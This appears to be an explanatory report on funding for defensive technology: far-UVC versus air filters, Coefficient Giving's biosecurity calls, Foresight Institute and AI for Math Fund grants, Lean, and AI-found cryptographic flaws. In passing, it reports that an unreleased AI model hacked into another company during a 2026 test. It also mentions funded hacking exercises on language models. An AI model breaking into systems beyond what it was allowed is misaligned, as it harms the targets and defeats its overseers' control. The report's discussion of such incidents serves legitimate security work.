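Clean indoor air protects people even when nobody has noticed an outbreak. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* makes this the main argument for ultraviolet lamps, which could stop an epidemic early without anyone knowing it had begun. Filters that run all day have the same advantage, so the choice between lamps and filters depends largely on cost.

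In 2026 Damon Binder, a senior researcher on Snyder-Beattie's team, argued that filters are better value than far-UVC. Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (2026). Kaufman also has ties to Open Philanthropy, which gave SecureBio $570,000 for an early-warning project he led.

They compared devices by equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the number of times per hour a room's air would have to be replaced to clean it as fast as the device does. Binder had priced far-UVC using a $2,500 lamp. Kaufman substituted the $500 Aerolamp and modelled it in a room of 30 square metres. The lamp provides 11.6 eACH when new, but its output fades, so it averages 9.8 over five years. The lamp and $16.50 of electricity cost $516.50 in total, or about $53 per eACH, the same as the cheapest filter, the AirFanta 3Pro.

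Kaufman then argued that the noise of filters makes lamps the better choice. A filter on its highest setting makes conversation difficult, so people turn it down or unplug it. Running it at half speed roughly halves the cleaning and doubles the cost per eACH. Lamps have a further advantage in large rooms, because the light travels farther and treats more air, while a filter cleans the same amount of air wherever it stands.

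| Room | Aerolamp, $ per eACH | AirFanta at half speed, $ per eACH |
|---|---|---|
| 30 square metres | $53 | $106 |
| 240 square metres | $272 | $848 |
| 240 square metres with a 6-metre ceiling | $369 | $2,035 |

The two large-room figures for the lamp are higher than Kaufman's, which were $230 and $316. He seems to have left out the fading there, although he included it for the small room. He gives 1.9 eACH for an ageing lamp in the larger room, so $516.50 works out to $272 per eACH. His conclusion still holds, because the filter would cost $424 per eACH in that room even at full speed.

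Binder replied that he had missed the Aerolamp and added it to his analysis. He accepted that lamps do better in large rooms and that noise can be a problem, but suspected that Kaufman had overstated how much cleaning capacity a filter loses at lower speeds. Kaufman pointed to a review in which the AirFanta lost 40 percent of its capacity when it ran more quietly. At that capacity, it would cost about $88 per eACH in the small room, still well above the lamp's cost.

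A more serious difficulty is that the lamp's effectiveness depends on the germ. Kaufman explained in the same discussion that his 11.6 eACH was the median for 25 bacteria and viruses, and that the estimates ranged from 0.44 to 44. For the toughest germ on the list, the lamp would cost nearly $1,400 per eACH. A filter catches particles whatever germ they carry, which gives a funder preparing for an unknown threat a strong reason to buy filters for ordinary rooms, even where the typical figures favour lamps. Filters also remove smoke and pollen, so people have a reason to run them every day.

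The evidence on far-UVC is encouraging but incomplete. Slides published by the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describe a test in which the lamps removed more than 99 percent of a mouse virus from the air of a busy room where staff cleaned mouse cages. There is still no comparable result showing that the lamps keep people from falling ill, and the Maryland flu experiment that Balvi helped to fund could not provide one.

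The slides list safety studies of human skin and of the eyes of mice and rats. They also show that the main American workplace guideline, which before 2022 allowed 23 millijoules per square centimetre in an eight-hour day, now allows 480 for skin and 160 for eyes. Kaufman's small-room installation stays within the guideline. Far-UVC also creates some ozone, so the room needs ventilation. The $500 lamp was not yet a certified product when Kaufman and Binder compared prices.

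Neither device would be available everywhere if an emergency happened next month. Snyder-Beattie is therefore interested in glycol vapours, the chemicals in theatrical fog, which experimenters tried in military barracks in the 1940s. He estimates that they would cut airborne germs about thirtyfold in a real building, and wants more research on the effects of breathing them for long periods. He also thinks households could improvise filters from furnace fans and insulation, but says someone needs to test whether this works.

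### The 2026 call for proposals

Coefficient Giving (2026) said in its latest call for proposals that the team wanted to "spend more and spend faster" because AI progress was making the problem more urgent. It planned to give more than $100 million that year. Anyone could apply by 11 May with a proposal of up to 500 words.

The core priorities in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) were protective equipment and clean air, safeguards on dangerous technology, policy work, and bringing new people into the field. Suggested projects included easily stockpiled disinfectant units and filters made from household textiles. The team said it was much less likely to fund far-UVC and metagenomic detection, which were outside the core. Snyder-Beattie had already given a reason for far-UVC's lower priority in 2025, when he said the lamps could not be everywhere within two years.

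Coefficient Giving chooses projects by how much they reduce catastrophic risk, and does not require the openness or decentralization that Buterin looks for in d/acc. It would pay for compulsory screening of DNA orders, identity checks on customers and, in exceptional cases, better intelligence on would-be attackers. These measures give companies and governments more control, which Buterin generally wants to avoid. The funder also supports efforts to stop anyone from making mirror bacteria, an approach closer to Bostrom's advice to delay dangerous technologies than to Buterin's first essay.

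The two approaches can also rank the same project differently. An open vaccine against a family of coronaviruses is close to an ideal d/acc project, and Balvi made one of its largest known grants to PopVax. But Snyder-Beattie has written that even a vaccine against all coronaviruses might be "hopelessly narrow" against a determined attacker.

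## Do the Foresight Institute and the AI for Math Fund pay for defence?

The Foresight Institute pays for some defence, mainly in computer security, and also funds brain research, longevity and nanotechnology. The AI for Math Fund pays for mathematics, though the tools it supports can also help programmers write secure software. However, AI that is good at mathematics has also turned out to be good at breaking codes.

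### A grant and a desk

The Foresight Institute announced two hubs in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* (November 2025). Each would combine grants, free office space and on-site computers. Foresight has since added a hub in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. It strongly prefers applicants who will work at a hub. This may build a lively community, but the best person for a project such as securing a power grid may live elsewhere.

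The Nodes are meant to keep control of AI from becoming concentrated. Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute* says five companies have 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and invites designs for a cluster of AI computers that an ordinary person could run at home. Foresight concedes that open computing can be dangerous. If home clusters became common, they would also weaken Buterin's proposed emergency pause on AI hardware, which would exempt consumer machines.

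The Foresight Institute's grants have become smaller and their subjects have changed. The 2025 terms below come from its *Secure AI Grant*, and the later terms come from its mid-2026 call for the Nodes and its autumn call.

| Call | Subjects | Typical grant | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Security, automated research and forecasting, groups of AI agents, neurotechnology | $10,000 to over $300,000 | $4.5–5.5 million |
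| Mid-2026 | Seven areas, with security first and longevity and nanotechnology last | $10,000 to $100,000 | About $3 million |
| Autumn 2026 | Local computing; coordination and accountability; AI-driven biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology | $30,000 to $100,000 | Not stated |

The budget fell by about two fifths between 2025 and mid-2026. The smaller sum also had to cover longevity and nanotechnology, which Foresight had previously supported through separate "fast grants" of around $10,000.

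By autumn, Foresight no longer listed security under its own heading, though it still wanted secure local computers and ways for AI agents to check one another. It said it was concentrating on areas that other funders neglect, which is a good reason to leave a field if enough money has arrived from elsewhere. But Foresight Institute's *II. Coordination and accountability* describes a "wake-up call" in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased AI model hacked into another company during a test.

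Foresight's new proposal for such incidents is to have insurers inspect AI companies and price their risks, which would give the companies a reason to be careful. This is close to Buterin's idea of legal liability and has the same weakness. Foresight acknowledges that the worst disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay.

### Using AI to defend computers

The security grants were meant to automate defence. For example, if a hospital's booking system had a flaw that let outsiders read patient records, an AI system would find the flaw and fix it. It would then write a mathematical proof that the repaired code keeps the records private, and attack the new version to look for anything the proof missed. Foresight argues that people working by hand can't keep up with attackers who use AI.

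Searching for flaws helps whoever does it first, attacker or defender. Proofs favour the defender much more, because an attacker needs only one flaw and gains little from a proof that a certain kind doesn't exist. If funding is judged strictly by how much it helps defence, the proof-writing part of the programme deserves it most.

The projects that Foresight has funded are more modest than this aim. The Foresight Institute's 2025 call for security proposals gave four examples of past work:

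- a study of how cryptography could protect AI systems and the hidden watermarks that identify AI-made material
- hacking exercises that measure how well language models can attack computers
- security training for companies that use language models
- a database of AI security incidents

These projects measure threats and teach people about them, but none is an automated defence system. The watermark researchers also expected to publish new attacks on existing schemes, according to the Foresight Institute's *Security Technologies for Securing AI Systems*. Another grant supported OpenMined, which was working with the UK government's AI safety institute to build technical infrastructure that would let outside researchers study AI companies' systems.

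In 2026 the Foresight Institute gave a grant to Lisa Thiergart's Security Level 5 Task Force, which writes security standards and advises AI companies. The task force aims to make it more likely that leading AI companies can withstand attacks by nation states by 2028, according to Foresight's page *Lisa Thiergart*. The group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a level of protection that could plausibly defeat even top-priority operations. Foresight has not said which part of the group's work it paid for.

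This grant works against the one for home computing. Better security at AI companies keeps dangerous models away from criminals and hostile governments, but it also helps those companies keep control of the most powerful systems. A funder in this case has to choose between defence and decentralization or, as Foresight does, fund some of each.

### Brains, nanomachines and hope

Many of Foresight's other grants pay for research tools. *Fast Grants in Longevity Biotechnology & Molecular Nanotechnology*, a newsletter from spring 2025, describes an open-source forecasting program from Benjamin Wilson of the prediction site Metaculus. In the same round, Uwe Kortshagen and Ed Boyden received money for silicon nanoparticles that would make living brain tissue scatter less light, so researchers could see deeper into it. Foresight also funded a report, published in late 2025, on how close scientists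 are to emulating a human brain on a computer.

Foresight says it supports brain research because it could improve humanity's "defensive position" as AI advances. The idea is that people with brain-computer interfaces, or digital copies of human minds, might keep up with AI. The argument depends on many steps, but Foresight asks for progress within one to three years.

Nanotechnology is even harder to count as defence, since Bostrom's 2002 paper included it among the dangers. Besides its grants, Foresight offers $250,000 to the first team that builds both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. In mid-2026 Foresight openly exempted longevity and nanotechnology projects from its AI safety criteria, which at least made clear that it was funding them for other reasons.

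Foresight's Existential Hope programme encourages people to imagine good futures, and it gives few grants. It runs a podcast, supports seven fellows a year, and in 2025 offered a $10,000 prize for the best hopeful meme, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*. The programme itself receives charitable funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, recommended $290,000 for it and a sister programme in October 2023, and another $485,000 in July 2026.

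The reasoning is that public discussion focuses too much on threats, and people who know only what they want to avoid will struggle to agree on what to build. The Future of Life Institute wants visions specific enough to guide how technology develops. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a podcast or a meme changed what an engineer worked on. These grants belong at the "thrive" end of Buterin's later version of d/acc.

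### How the AI for Math Fund grew

Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9.2 million. The fund received 280 applications, and XTX roughly doubled the money because so many of them were good. In September 2025, the fund awarded $18 million to 29 projects, the University of Cambridge reported. About one applicant in ten succeeded, and the average grant was roughly $620,000.

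In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy announced another $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. It set aside $10.5 million for a second round of large grants and $3 million for small grants and other support for the field. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* promised decisions on the large grants by August. The announcement is dated 5 March 2025, which must be a mistake, since it mentions the September 2025 winners and gives a deadline of 30 March 2026.

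The AI for Math Fund backs work that could help the whole field and is unlikely to happen otherwise, especially projects that no single university or company has an incentive to do. Mathematicians build careers by proving theorems and get much less credit for tidying a database. A company that builds a good dataset may prefer to keep it private. So the fund pays for open tools and datasets, which are public goods.

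Several winners fit this rule well. MIT News described a project to connect a large database of number theory with Mathlib, the main library of computer-checked mathematics. Anton Leykin at Georgia Tech is linking the proof assistant Lean with Macaulay2, a program for algebra. But two Cambridge professors won a grant to design new kinds of neural network, which is closer to ordinary academic research, and other funders might well have supported it.

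### Kevin Buzzard's dataset

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, is translating the statements of hundreds of recent theorems, but not necessarily their proofs, into Lean. The project will last two years and employ four postgraduate researchers, according to Jasutan in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*.

Stating a research theorem in Lean can be hard because the theorem may rely on dozens of concepts that nobody has yet defined in Lean. The team has to define them first, and other people can then use the definitions. AI developers can use the finished statements to train systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean.

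Accurate statements matter because a proof assistant does not check whether a statement is the one the mathematician intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", the claim becomes false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Other mistakes make a hard theorem trivial, and Lean will then accept a proof of the trivial statement even though the intended theorem remains unproved.

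When Imperial announced the grant, it said that current tools could handle only school-level mathematics, which is no longer true. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task that a separate project had begun in December 2023. AI systems may now be able to do much of the translation that Buzzard's team planned to do by hand. Expert-checked statements are still valuable, perhaps more so, because AI can produce proofs much faster than people can read the statements being proved.

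### Searching for proofs

Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton are working on better ways for computers to search for proofs. UCLA describes two tests of their method, one of which is Sidorenko's conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain patterns appear least often in a network when its links are random.

The other concerns whether a formula built from true-or-false statements can be made true by any combination of their values. A method called resolution can prove that none does. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", since A is either true or false. If repeatedly combining statements in this way produces a contradiction, the formula can never be true.

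Solving this problem is directly useful in security. An engineer can write a formula that is true only if some input makes a chip or program do something forbidden. A proof that the formula can't be true shows that no such input exists. Such proofs are hard to find because the number of possible steps grows enormously, so a better search method could help engineers as well as mathematicians.

### The gift to Lean and Mathlib

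In July 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX Markets, separately gave $10 million for the software that much of this work depends on. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* reports that $5 million went to the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and $5 million to Mathlib.

Lean checks every proof the same way, whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote it. Mathlib supplies results that have already passed these checks, so nobody has to start from the beginning. Volunteers built Mathlib but couldn't review new contributions fast enough, so part of Gerko's money pays for professional reviewers.

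Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that it could not be run to the standard people now expect without philanthropic money. But Gerko is one of several donors. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) lists an earlier $5 million from Simons Foundation International, and $20 million that the cryptocurrency billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University in 2021 for a centre devoted to Lean. Lean would probably have survived without Gerko's money, though with fewer staff and slower improvements.

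Simons Foundation money also helped finish a volunteer project to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Volunteers had spent their weekends on it. In June 2025, the foundation brought 57 young researchers to New York for a two-week workshop, and they finished the remaining pieces in five working days.

### From checking proofs to checking software

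At the fund's launch, Gerko said it would give mathematicians the tools to advance their field. Tom Kalil, who heads Renaissance Philanthropy, named code that a computer can verify as a possible benefit, and later mentioned stronger hardware and software security. The argument that the fund supports defence therefore comes partly from the funder, but it is secondary to the goal of advancing mathematics.

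To verify software, programmers state exactly what a program should do, translate the program into Lean and prove that it does this for every possible input. Ordinary testing can't give the same assurance because it checks only some of the inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

Companies already use Lean for this. The Lean FRO's history of the project includes Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, and Microsoft's verification of cryptographic programs in its SymCrypt library. Both are defences in widely used products. But a proof covers only what the programmers thought to specify. If they prove that a program gives the right answer but don't check whether its running time reveals a password, the password may still leak.

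The AI for Math Fund pays for little defensive work directly. Judging by their titles, only one of the 28 projects on Renaissance Philanthropy's list of 2025 winners is mainly about software. It uses language models to reason about programs that continually respond to outside events. Better proof tools should help software engineers too, but a funder whose main goal was computer security would have chosen different projects.

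### What did the grants add to the breakthroughs of 2026?

AI systems produced a series of proofs in 2026, and many of them were checked with Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month with a version for Lean. The result implies that for many practical problems, such as finding the best way to divide up a network, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest known puzzles. Another proof, on a problem about distances between points, ran to 1.2 million lines of Lean, too many for a human referee to check line by line.

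These results are a strong reason to have shared checking tools such as Lean. Anyone can use Lean to run the proof again, so mathematicians don't have to trust companies with a commercial interest in impressive results.

These results are much weaker evidence for the grants, because company models found the proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already used Lean and Mathlib to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, five months before the fund launched. The first winners received their awards only in September 2025, for projects lasting up to two years. The fund therefore cannot have started this wave of AI proofs, and its projects had little time to influence it.

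Gerko's gift has a better claim, since it went to software that the companies were already using. But those companies can afford to fund Lean themselves, and some now do. Harmonic, an AI company that relies on Lean, made its first donation in February 2026, and in July Amazon made the largest in the nonprofit's history. The fund's money is likely to matter more for work in which companies have no stake, such as connecting specialist databases or having experts check what formal statements mean.

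### Mathematics for codebreakers

Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in a reasonable time, so better mathematics can break it. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 in computing, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key cuts the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times less.

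Software verification would not have prevented this. A Lean proof could show that a program carries out HAWK exactly as its designers intended, but the weakness was in the design.

The best reply is that finding such a flaw before anyone relies on the scheme is itself defence. HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, so AI mathematics clearly helped the defenders in this case. An attacker who found the flaw later and kept quiet could have forged signatures for years.

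The reply is weaker for encryption that people already use, because replacing it can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about further weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says they had restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed that disclosure needs care but opposed slowing the research, arguing that other countries and laboratories will make the same discoveries.

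*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyberattacks, argues that research funding can influence whether AI tools favour attackers or defenders. For mathematics, that would mean funding attempts to break new encryption before it comes into use, and verified replacements for when old encryption fails, as well as general mathematical ability.

It would also mean deciding when to publish. The AI for Math Fund requires grantees to make all code, data and results open. Foresight used to allow exceptions but has required open-source results since autumn 2026. Openness suits a library of theorems, but a grantee whose program found a flaw in a bank's encryption would need time to warn the bank before publishing.
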